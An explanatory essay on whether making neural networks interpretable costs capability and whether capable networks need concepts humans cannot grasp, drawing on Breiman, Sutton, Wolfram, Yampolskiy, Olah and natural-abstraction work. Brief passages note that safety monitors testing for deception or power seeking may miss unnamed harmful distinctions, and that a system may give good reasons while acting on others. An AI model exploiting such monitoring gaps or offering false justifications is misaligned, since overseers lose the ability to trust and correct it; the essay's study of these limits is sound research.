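# Does interpretability cost capability, and do neural networks need concepts humans cannot grasp?

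## The two claims and how they are connected

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an artificial intelligence system produces its outputs. Most current systems are neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of programming by hand, so nobody writes down the method the finished system uses. Some researchers hold that a system people can understand must be weaker. A separate, more radical claim is that the strongest networks must use concepts no human could grasp. Either claim can be true while the other is false, and different evidence bears on each, though discussions often treat them as one.

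### Networks, features and concepts

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule. The last layer's numbers are the output. Developers choose the layout and the training data, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built. They also note the oddity that researchers know every weight and can compute every intermediate number exactly, yet typically cannot say how the network does its task.

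Researchers lack the right set of variables. They look for features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that track some property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons, the individual numbers in a layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of one neuron that is active for both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. If each feature gets one of these almost perpendicular directions, the features interfere a little, but the interference is tolerable as long as few of them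 are active at once.

Here, a concept is a category or quantity that a person or a network uses to sort cases and draw conclusions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the word similarly and adds that a concept need not have a natural human description. A definition that required one would rule out ungraspable concepts before anyone had looked for them.

Researchers can try to explain a network after training, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Developers can also make a system interpretable by design, which means building or training it under a constraint meant to make it understandable. Some constraints concern meaning. In a concept bottleneck, the prediction has to pass through a layer of concepts, some or all of them named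 by people. A bird classifier might first have to predict the wing colour and beak shape, then predict the species from those alone. Other constraints concern structure. Developers might force most of a network's connections to zero so that people have fewer to trace, without restricting which concepts the network forms.

Explaining a trained model doesn't change its weights, so it cannot lower the model's accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) makes this point about several popular tools, but adds that some of them describe a simpler substitute and may misdescribe the real model. A rule that systems must be explained before they are deployed can still reduce the capability available, because it excludes systems that nobody can explain.

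### The cost claim

The cost claim is that interpretability requirements reduce capability. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, that interpretable models are fundamentally less expressive. Model A is more expressive than model B if A can approximate every function that B can. Lower expressivity does not necessarily mean worse performance, because a more expressive model can fit noise, and its extra expressivity doesn't help if the simpler model can already represent the function the task requires. The paper also treats highly complex models as uninterpretable by definition, which settles part of the dispute through the choice of definition.

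*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a more empirical version of the claim, that strong models often get their results from complex, distributed correlations that people find hard to interpret. *Transparent AI* (2025) cites an opposing argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues (2022), that interpretable models can match or beat opaque ones in many high-stakes uses. But it concedes that opaque models may have a larger advantage when the data have very many dimensions or the patterns are subtle.

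Much of this dispute is hard to follow because "cost" covers different losses. It helps to give them names.

- **Accuracy cost** is performance lost at equal resources. A concept bottleneck incurs it when the list of permitted concepts leaves out something relevant to the task. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, where the best opaque method beat the main transparent one by less than 5% in accuracy on average.
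- **Computing cost** is the extra data or computing that a developer must spend to reach equal performance. Barez and colleagues say that structural constraints such as sparsity lower accuracy, but that developers can recover it by scaling up. Superposition suggests one reason for the extra expense: a network that may not overlap its features needs more neurons to hold the same number of them. Experiments on language models can measure this cost directly.
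- **Design cost** is the loss from giving up the most capable kind of system altogether, because nobody knows how to build an interpretable equivalent at any price. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, described such a gap in the discussion under a post by evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. He thought that "principled model design", or designing a model from an understanding of how it works, needed a lot of progress before it could seriously compete with ordinary training.

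These categories overlap in practice. A developer who would need a thousand times the computing to keep a system interpretable will not build it, so the computing requirement also limits which designs are used. Still, a study that finds a small loss of accuracy on tables of medical data provides very little evidence about what a chatbot's design would have to give up to make it interpretable.

### The ungraspability claim

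The ungraspability claim is that capable networks must contain concepts people cannot grasp. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notation, $C_M$ is the set of concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ is the set its human interpreter understands. If $C_H$ contains all of $C_M$, the human already understands every concept the machine uses. Any machine concepts the human does not understand form the set $C_M \setminus C_H$. Its subset $C_A$ contains the concepts that play a causal part in the machine's computation and are fundamentally incomprehensible to people.

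Suppose a chess network scores positions using material, king safety and a pattern P that no player has a name for. Human players have the concepts of material and king safety. They also have a concept the network lacks, that of a position likely to fluster a tired opponent. $C_M \setminus C_H$ then contains only P, which may or may not belong to $C_A$. If a researcher deletes P from the network's activity and its scores stay the same, P has no causal role and does not count. If P does matter but a grandmaster could learn it from a few hundred well-chosen positions, P is an unfamiliar concept, one that nobody has now but people could learn. P is an ungraspable concept only if nobody could learn it, however much time, teaching or tools they had.

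Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe the members of $C_A$ as "effectively untranslatable" into human concepts, which is a weaker condition than being incomprehensible. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a modern physicist arriving in 500 AD with electronics and struggling to explain how they work. Nobody could have translated "electric charge" into the vocabulary of that time, but a bright pupil could presumably have learned the concept, given some years and a laboratory.

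Writers use "alien" for both unfamiliar concepts and ungraspable ones, which causes confusion. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an alien concept is one beyond human comprehension. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, call certain concepts from the chess program AlphaZero "alien, but learnable", after researchers had taught them to four top grandmasters. Olah's 2019 comment falls between the two uses. He expected alien abstractions to take more and more effort to understand, but to be very useful to anyone who internalised them. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish further senses of the word that concern a system's capabilities or goals rather than its concepts. Their remainder consists of every distinction in a model that has no adequate counterpart among the concepts "available" to humans,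 but the definition leaves open whether that means available today or ever.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) offers a practical test of grasping a concept, which is whether a person can predict how the concept applies to new cases. Success is decent evidence of grasp, but failure shows only that one course of teaching did not work, not that none could. The test also needs some limit on tools, since a person with a calculator and enough time could work out the value of any feature by hand. Hewitt and colleagues remark that access to the network's exact computation does not count as understanding it. A better standard would require people to predict from a description much shorter than the network itself, in line with the connection that Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw between understanding and compression. The size of $C_A$ depends partly on how much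 shorter the description must be, which is a matter of choice.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the natural reason to think that capable networks must have concepts humans cannot grasp. There may be more useful abstractions than the human ones, and a system under pressure to predict well would find them. The essay predicts this in theoretical physics and mathematics but considers it unlikely for everyday objects such as dogs. As it stands, this argument supports only the claim that the concepts would be unfamiliar, not that humans could not grasp them.

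Pierucci and colleagues add a counting argument. There are only countably many finite descriptions, but uncountably many ways to divide up an idealised network's internal states, so some of those divisions have no finite description. They acknowledge that this doesn't show which divisions a trained network uses. Real networks have finitely many states, so every division has a finite description, though it may be too long to be useful.

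### The argument that joins the claims

Put together, the two ideas make an argument with three premises.

1. On some task, the best performance requires a system to use a concept C, and no substitute for C does as well.
2. No person can grasp C, whatever the time, teaching or tools.
3. The interpretability requirement demands that people understand every concept the system uses.
4. Therefore a system that meets the requirement cannot use C, and performs below the best on that task.

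The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Someone can reject the argument and still accept the cost claim, because interpretability could reduce capability for reasons unrelated to C.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, supply a clean case. They prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the system's behaviour. For interpretability they substitute a condition they take to be necessary for it, that the explanation be short, because people can read and remember only so much. Apart from terms of logarithmic size or smaller, their result is

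$$\text{expected log-perplexity} + \text{length of explanation} \;\geq\; \text{expected complexity of output given input}$$

Perplexity measures how badly the system predicts, and the complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. When the right-hand side is large, either the system predicts badly or its faithful explanation is long. The proof does not involve any concept that humans cannot grasp. A million-page explanation in plain English would also fail the shortness condition.

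One can object that shortness is too strict a requirement. In a comment on evhub's post, Wei Dai summarised Olah's picture of success as a network translated into readable code, possibly as long as the Linux kernel. Many programmers together understand the kernel, though probably no single person has all of it in mind. If this shared understanding counts, length alone does not make a system uninterpretable, but it does mean that understanding the system takes more work.

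Likewise, the ungraspability claim can be true even when interpretability does not reduce capability. Suppose no human can grasp the chess network's pattern P, but another network plays equally well with concepts any club player could learn. A rule against P would then not reduce how well networks can play. The first premise is therefore about what a task requires, because the conclusion would not follow merely from a network containing an ungraspable concept.

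Each premise has opponents. Those who hold, with Rudin, that interpretable models can match opaque ones deny that top performance needs C, at least on the tasks they study. *Improving Explanations* describes their position as accepting the trade-off in theory but holding that it seldom appears in practice. Others accept that networks will use concepts people do not have, but believe people can learn all the important ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this view explanatory optimism and offer it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. Olah hoped for something similar with the Go program AlphaGo Zero, but called his own answer "wild speculation". *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post on its author's differences with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the pessimistic view that interpreting a sufficiently alien system yields at best weak correlations that generalise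 badly.

One can also accept that C is both necessary and ungraspable, and relax the requirement instead. Suzuki and Wang recommend this, advising developers and regulators to give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for the application. Pierucci and colleagues observe that researchers can locate an internal representation, alter it and measure the effects without being able to say what it means. Gabriel Goh, then a colleague of Olah's, wanted something closer to the strict reading. He said in the same 2019 discussion that an interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy, and that his team had no interest in approximations. The drawback of relaxing the requirement is that whatever goes unexplained may still drive behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues make this point about safety monitoring, which tests for categories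 people can already specify, such as deception or power seeking, and may miss a harmful distinction that falls under none of them.

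## The case that understanding must cost capability

The claim that understanding must reduce capability is older than today's neural networks. The statistician Leo Breiman argued for a version of it in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) by comparing prediction methods on real data. Later writers have based their arguments for it on the history of AI, the theory of computation and the size of current models.

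### Accuracy against simplicity

In 2001, Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians began by assuming that a particular kind of equation had produced their data, and then estimated the numbers in it. Breiman belonged to a minority who treated the process behind the data as unknown and accepted any procedure that predicted new cases well. He formed this view during thirteen years as a consultant.

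Breiman's main evidence concerns decision trees, which are flow charts of questions that end in a prediction. Anyone can follow one. He built a tree from records of delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the state's judges. One branch singled out a slow district, and he overheard one judge tell another that this was no surprise. He graded trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction.

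A random forest predicts better than a single decision tree. The computer grows 50 or 100 trees, randomly limiting which variables each tree can use at each branch, and they vote on the answer. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. The error fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer cases and from 12.4% to 3.4% on recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Because nobody can follow a vote among 100 trees, Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability. He concluded that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called this the Occam dilemma, after the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

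He advised people to find the most accurate predictor first and then extract information from it, rather than give up on understanding. One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements for each. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that adds up weighted measurements, got 17.4% of outcomes wrong, and a forest got 12.3% wrong. The regression was easier to read, but it would have led doctors to the wrong measurements. Its weights suggested that measurements 7 and 11 mattered most, yet a regression on those two alone got 22.9% wrong, worse than the 20.6% from assuming that everybody survives. The forest pointed to measurements 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone got only 14.3% wrong.

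The same data also partly support his opponents. When Breiman ran a logistic regression on measurement 12 alone, its error was 15.7%, lower than that of the regression on all nineteen. The forest's whole advantage amounts to about eight patients, and a formula with a single measurement recovers about a third of it, once somebody knows which measurement to use.

Ten data sets, most of them small tables from one public repository, are also a narrow base for a general rule. In each comparison the simple model was a tree grown by one standard algorithm, and another simple model might have done better. Brad Efron, a statistician who commented on the paper, warned that researchers can easily put less effort into tuning the dull old method than the exciting new one. Another commentator, Bruce Hoadley, worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac. He had built a points table with 162 weights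 covering 27 characteristics of a customer, and it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Hoadley had a commercial interest in such tables and didn't claim that the result would hold everywhere. Breiman replied that it was an exception but gave no figures to show how rare such results were. Cynthia Rudin later based a broader reply on another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often predict about equally well.

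Another commentator, David Cox, objected that Breiman's comparisons tested methods on new cases of the same kind as the old ones, while people often want predictions for changed conditions. He gave the example of predicting how cancer rates would change if the medical use of X-rays were cut by 10%. Breiman agreed that such predictions become shaky without some understanding of the underlying process. For these problems, good prediction may depend partly on understanding.

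Breiman's comparisons establish that certain readable methods are less accurate on certain kinds of data, but not that every possible readable model would be. In his rejoinder, Breiman held to his position and said that science evolves from simple models to complex ones, as physics did from Newton to general relativity. But physicists understand general relativity even though it is harder than Newton's theory, so his example also shows that people can understand a more complex model.

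### Built-in knowledge against computing power

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argues that researchers repeated the same mistake over 70 years of AI research. They build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which satisfies them and improves the program for a while, but then it stops improving. Eventually a method that uses less human knowledge and far more computation overtakes it, because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially.

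In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants encoded what they knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges and cylinders, but modern networks assume very little about images and perform much better.

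Sutton's essay doesn't mention interpretability. It implies that interpretability reduces capability only if making a system understandable usually means making it use human ideas. A concept bottleneck with a fixed list, such as the bird classifier's, does use human ideas, because its designers decide in advance what matters about birds. On Sutton's account, the fixed list should help the classifier while data and computing are scarce and hold it back once they are plentiful. Breiman's paper contains an example of the early stage, in which a neural network that researchers had crafted for handwritten postcode digits had an error of 5.1%, against 6.2% for a general-purpose random forest.

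This is a good argument against fixed lists of human concepts, but it doesn't extend easily to other kinds of interpretability. Sutton's lesson is about what designers build into a system before training, whereas researchers who study a trained network are looking for what it has already learned. A network that learned chess without any human advice may still have a feature for king safety, and finding that feature doesn't make it play worse. The methods that won in Sutton's examples also don't all seem harder to understand than the ones they beat. He describes the chess program's search as the simpler approach, and anyone can learn how such a search works, even if the list of positions behind a single move is far too long to read.

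The argument also largely doesn't apply to sparse connections, because they build in no assumptions about birds or chess. But they may need more computing, and Sutton's reasoning does apply to that. If an interpretable system needs ten times the computing of an ordinary one, cheaper chips won't close the gap, because a rival can buy the same chips and use all of their power for performance. Sutton similarly points out that the time researchers spend encoding human knowledge leaves them less time for general methods.

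Sutton also makes a stronger claim, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. If he is right, nobody will find a short account of any capable mind. But his only support is the failure of hand-built systems, which has another possible explanation. People may be bad at writing down in advance what a good chess player knows, but still be able to recognise much of it in a trained network.

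Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience, whereas language models learn from human data. They say more efficient ways of thinking "surely exist, using non-human languages", as quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. Crouse, in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reports that they acknowledge the risk of systems that are difficult to interpret. This connects Sutton's work to the claim that understanding must reduce capability much more directly than his 2019 essay did. It is still a prediction, and people might be able to translate a non-human language.

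### Computations without shortcuts

In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram notes that engineers know a lot about building neural networks but have no "scientific big picture" of what goes on inside them. He suspects there may be no tidy picture to find. In his view, training tries out a vast number of possible computations and keeps whatever happens to work, and most of what works has no short explanation.

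The idea behind this is computational irreducibility, which Wolfram developed in his work on cellular automata. A simple cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a next colour to each of the eight possible colour patterns of three cells, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

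Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the previous step. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a regular pattern of nested triangles. A formula gives the colour of any cell at any step, so a person can find the colour of a cell at step one million without computing the earlier steps. The middle cell, for example, is white at every step after the start.

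Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. Look at whether the left neighbour was black, and at whether the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. If exactly one of these is true, the cell turns black. From a single black cell, the first rows are:

```
....#....
...###...
..##..#..
.##.####.
##..#...#
```

The middle column of rule 30 starts black, black, white, black, black, and nobody has found a pattern in it. People find the colour of the middle cell at step one million by running the rule for about a million steps. Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible, but Wolfram takes the rule to be irreducible, meaning that no method can predict its behaviour with much less work than running it.

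Suppose that training usually produces computations like rule 30 rather than ones like rule 90. A researcher could then follow every step inside a network and still have no description of it shorter than the steps themselves. Developers who insisted on a network they could summarise would rule out most of the solutions that training could have produced.

However, a process can be irreducible and still intelligible. Two sentences can completely explain Rule 30, even though people lack a way to predict its later states without computing each step. They rarely need such a shortcut for a neural network, because running it on a given input takes very little time. Networks are hard to understand because the rule itself consists of billions of weights, and irreducibility doesn't show that those weights have no shorter description.

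We also have reason to expect some order in any network that works. A system that only stored its training examples would get those right but fail on everything else. A network that recognises cats in new photographs must treat an enormous number of different pixel patterns alike, so it has found some regularity. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* goes further and conjectures that any model with predictive value must be at least partly interpretable or explainable. But the same review compares interpreting a deep network to predicting a pseudo-random number generator, which people can do in principle but not in practice.

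Wolfram could grant all this and reply that a messy process can produce a regular result. "It tells cats from dogs" is a short and accurate description of what a network does, but it doesn't explain the mechanism, which might really be a tangle of accidents. However, he would also need to show that messy mechanisms perform better than tidy ones. If training finds messy mechanisms only because there are more of them, then an equally capable tidy network may exist, and the drawback is the extra effort of searching for it. How much effort that takes depends on how rare tidy networks are, which studies of simple automata can't settle for a language model.

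Wolfram has reissued the essay as a book with the same thesis, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram Media). The publisher's summary attributes learning to "the natural complexity of the computational universe" and says that even minimal models built from simple rules can learn.

### Explanations that are too small

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions of a sufficiently advanced system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His argument begins with size, because a large network combines billions of weights in each decision. An exact report of that calculation is a copy of the network, and reading a billion weights at one per second would take a person about 32 years. Any shorter report omits part of the calculation, so it can't be completely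 accurate.

His example is a lender whose network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. The lender could explain a refusal by naming the one or two facts that counted most. But the others also contributed, and a decision based on those one or two alone might have been different.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the same kind of argument in a 2025 essay against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's methods from its internal parts. They argue that any explanation small enough for a person to understand must omit much of what a huge model does.

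Yampolskiy backs up the point with a counting argument about data compression. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ binary digits, but the number of shorter strings is only

$$2^0 + 2^1 + \dots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1$$

No method can give every string of length $N$ its own shorter description, so at least one string must be incompressible. Yampolskiy treats a decision, together with the data and model behind it, as such a string. He argues that a system that makes only decisions it can explain would no longer make the best decision, which is the most explicit form of the claim that understanding must reduce capability.

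The counting argument is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and trained networks are not a random sample of them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list, but a short program can produce a million digits of pi, which look just as disorderly. A network's weights depend partly on the random numbers it started with and partly on regularities in its training data, so how far people can compress it is a question for experiment. According to the same physics review, physicists commonly train smaller, more readable models to imitate opaque ones that classify particle collisions, a process called "distilling". They use the smaller models where decisions have to be very fast, as in the system that selects which collisions to record at the Large Hadron Collider. These tasks are narrow, so success on them doesn't show that anyone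 could distil a chatbot in the same way.

Yampolskiy's argument also depends heavily on requiring 100% accuracy, as Suzuki and Wang's theorem does on requiring complete faithfulness. In the mortgage example, the lender could measure what the short explanation misses. If the two main facts alone gave the network's decision for 97 of every 100 applicants, the explanation would be useful and its error would be known, though a regulator who suspects discrimination may care most about the other three applicants.

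Yampolskiy himself gives an example of a short explanation that is good enough. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. Nobody needs to know the program's weights to check this. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, would call this a justification, meaning a good reason for the decision, rather than an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. A justification may be enough for chess, but it is much less reassuring if we worry that a system gives good reasons for what it does while acting on others.

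Freiesleben and König accept that simple explanations of a complex model always leave out some of its aspects, but conclude that researchers need several kinds of explanation, each covering what another misses. This is compatible with the size argument, because a model too big for one person to understand can still have parts that people understand, as the Linux kernel does. Yampolskiy separately claims that some ideas are too hard for any human being, but he bases this on supposed fixed limits of the mind, and it doesn't follow from the number of weights.

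Understanding a network piece by piece only works if the pieces mean something on their own, and single neurons often don't. Superposition is one possible reason, and dropout is another. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, and Freiesleben and König point out that this forces the network to spread information across many neurons. They also note that researchers can find a neuron in a bird classifier that seems to represent wings, remove it, and see little or no change in the predictions. Features spread across many neurons may still be readable with the right tools. But if a decision depends on a huge number of tiny contributions, researchers could describe each one correctly and still not understand the decision.

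Even then, capability suffers only if people refuse to use decisions they can't fully explain, or if the system has to avoid making them, as in Yampolskiy's objection. The loss then depends on how much the unexplained part contributed. Breiman's hepatitis data allow a rough estimate for one small problem. The forest's error was 14.3% with a single measurement and 12.3% with all nineteen, a difference of about three patients in 155.

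## The case that the difficulty is practical

Many researchers think large networks are very hard, but not impossible, for people to understand. They think the obstacle is the amount of work, which enough effort, computing power or help from other AI systems would overcome. If they are right, interpretability takes labour and time, and it reduces capability only when developers have to hold a system back because that work isn't finished.

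### Translating a network into code

Chris Olah thinks people can reverse-engineer a neural network much as a patient engineer can sometimes turn a compiled program's machine instructions, which hardly anyone can read, back into something readable. He thinks this is possible even though nobody wrote source code for the network. According to evhub (the username of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger), Olah's reason is that networks seem to learn meaningful features. On this view, anyone willing to put in the effort could work out what all the features do, if necessary by inspecting every neuron.

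Olah's team found a pattern in image classifiers that suggests what the code might look like. To recognise a dog whichever way it faces, the networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the results. As code, the last step would be a single line that is easy to read, `dog = dog_facing_left or dog_facing_right`.

Wei Dai doubted that such code could be faithful, because networks calculate with continuous quantities and programs like the Linux kernel work in discrete steps. Gabriel Goh answered that people also understand numerical programs, such as SIFT, a hand-written method for finding distinctive points in an image. He didn't expect the code to reproduce every output exactly, because rounding errors in computer arithmetic make that nearly impossible. His team was prepared to round the weights and delete any that didn't affect the final accuracy.

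Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match the network's internal activity at every layer, not just its outputs. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods, and someone who had studied only one wouldn't know how the other worked. The stricter standard matters for safety because two methods that give the same outputs on every test may still give different outputs on an untested input.

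Olah's optimism rests largely on experience. He recalled that in 2013 many people thought it was impossible to understand vision networks, and that his first three years or so included many false starts. By 2019 his team was making progress in working through a fairly sophisticated vision network. People usually replied that his approach would fail on networks that plan, use language or are much larger. He thought this a reasonable concern but warned against moving the goalposts. In the same discussion, Ben Pace contrasted him with Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had also tried to make machine learning systems understandable. She had made little progress and saw no principled reason to expect full success. Neither experience is strong evidence, because people often fail at a problem for years before somebody solves it, and methods that work on one kind of network may not work on another.

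Daniel Filan, who later reviewed evhub's post, objected that a system can use easily understood concepts without making them easy to find. Humans have such concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of the brain. Brains are somewhat harder to study than artificial networks, where researchers can measure and change every number exactly. But Filan expected that inspecting weights and neurons by hand would not scale to larger networks.

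A rough calculation suggests that the interactions between features would take far more work to check than the features themselves would take to understand. Suppose a network has a million features and a researcher needs an hour to understand each one. That is about 500 years of full-time work, which 500 people could finish in a year. But a million features form about 500 billion pairs, and checking each pair for one second would take almost 16,000 years without a break. Understanding the whole network is therefore realistic only if most features don't interact with one another, or if people can sort them into groups with few connections between the groups. Programmers divide the Linux kernel into parts so that someone working on one part can ignore most of the others, but ordinary training doesn't directly reward a network for having such divisions.

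Researchers might describe a network's features correctly and still be unable to answer broader questions about its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this problem to physics, where scientists don't generally know whether they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from the laws of particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think people can overcome this obstacle. They see a further limit when a system contains several models or relies on outside tools, because explaining each model may not explain the whole system, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock.

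Understanding a network could also make it more capable. Olah pointed out that most machine learning experiments give a researcher only one or two bits of information, such as whether the error went up or down, while somebody who understood the network could see what to change. His team found that in the image classifier InceptionV1, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curves all form in one place, which suggested that adding neurons there might help. Meanwhile, someone else had got much better results by adding new layers at random and trying a dozen other changes. Filan made a similar point about Go. Strong programs had changed how people play, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game from a program's internals. Researchers have since learned new things about chess from the internals of AlphaZero.

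### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Olah's plan assumes that people can understand whatever they find in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this assumption into a general conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Implicit explanatory knowledge means, roughly, that the system's workings capture some structure in the world rather than merely storing answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of the complexity class to future work.

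The strong form of this view allows people enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. The idea is modelled on computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory. If human understanding is similarly universal, as the physicist David Deutsch has argued, a person could eventually follow what a machine works out in a second, though it might take years.

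Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form. If researchers couldn't understand most of the concepts that matter in a network, they couldn't explain the network, however precisely they measured its activity. A convincing argument against the weak form should therefore make people in the field consider working on something else. But the field's dependence on the weak form is not evidence that it is true.

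A network must find regularities to work on new data, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that regularities make short descriptions possible. This gives some reason for hope. For example, a person can reproduce the positions of an idealised pendulum over time using only an equation and the pendulum's starting state. But people might not be able to understand a short description of a network. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note, a zip file is shorter than the original file but isn't obviously easier to understand.

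A bigger problem with the strong form is that nobody can test it yet, because the class of networks it covers hasn't been defined. If a team worked on a network for twenty years and still couldn't understand one of its concepts, a defender of the principle could say that the team needed more time or that the network was outside the class.

The weak form is easier to test, because researchers could measure how much of the variation in a network's behaviour their explanations account for. But as in the mortgage example, an explanation can be right about nearly every case and still miss the few that matter most, such as the rare requests that lead a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Whether that counts as understanding "most important behaviour" depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and note that someone trying to guarantee the safety of a critical system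 may need a much more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it.

### Natural abstractions

Evidence that networks and people tend to learn the same concepts would support explanatory optimism. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectures in his natural abstraction hypothesis that the world's structure leads many different kinds of learner to roughly the same concepts.

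Two small regions far apart in a sealed container of gas each contain an enormous number of molecules, all with their own positions and speeds. Collisions magnify any slight uncertainty about where the molecules were, so knowing their exact arrangement in one region soon doesn't help predict the arrangement in the other. But once the gas has settled, the temperature is the same everywhere, so measuring it in one region gives a good prediction for the other. Any learner that has to predict one region from the other, whether a person or a neural network, will therefore find temperature useful and the molecular details useless. If its memory is limited, it has a good reason to keep only the temperature.

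In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth applies the same reasoning to ordinary objects. A gear contains huge numbers of vibrating atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. He expects that for most systems a fairly small summary contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world, that these summaries are the concepts people already use, and that many kinds of learner will find them. He regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. In an early simulation, he generated random networks of variables that influenced one another in simple linear ways. Two distant regions of 110 variables each shared information with only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This supports the claim that the summaries are small, but it can't show that they match human concepts, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

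Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. They imagine two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the observations with a latent variable $\Lambda$, a quantity that they don't observe directly. In the gas example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of the two regions and $\Lambda$ could be the temperature. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have to do with each other:

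$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. You can work it out from either region, and once you know it, the details of one region give you no further information about the other.

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural and that Bob's satisfies at least mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows Bob's could in principle calculate hers. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine Alice's latent, so it is information that they share. But given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ share no further information, so Bob's latent must already contain Alice's.

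They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if she can calculate hers from $X_1$ alone. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice must be able to calculate her latent from either variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single flip of a fair coin. According to the theorem, someone who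 knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

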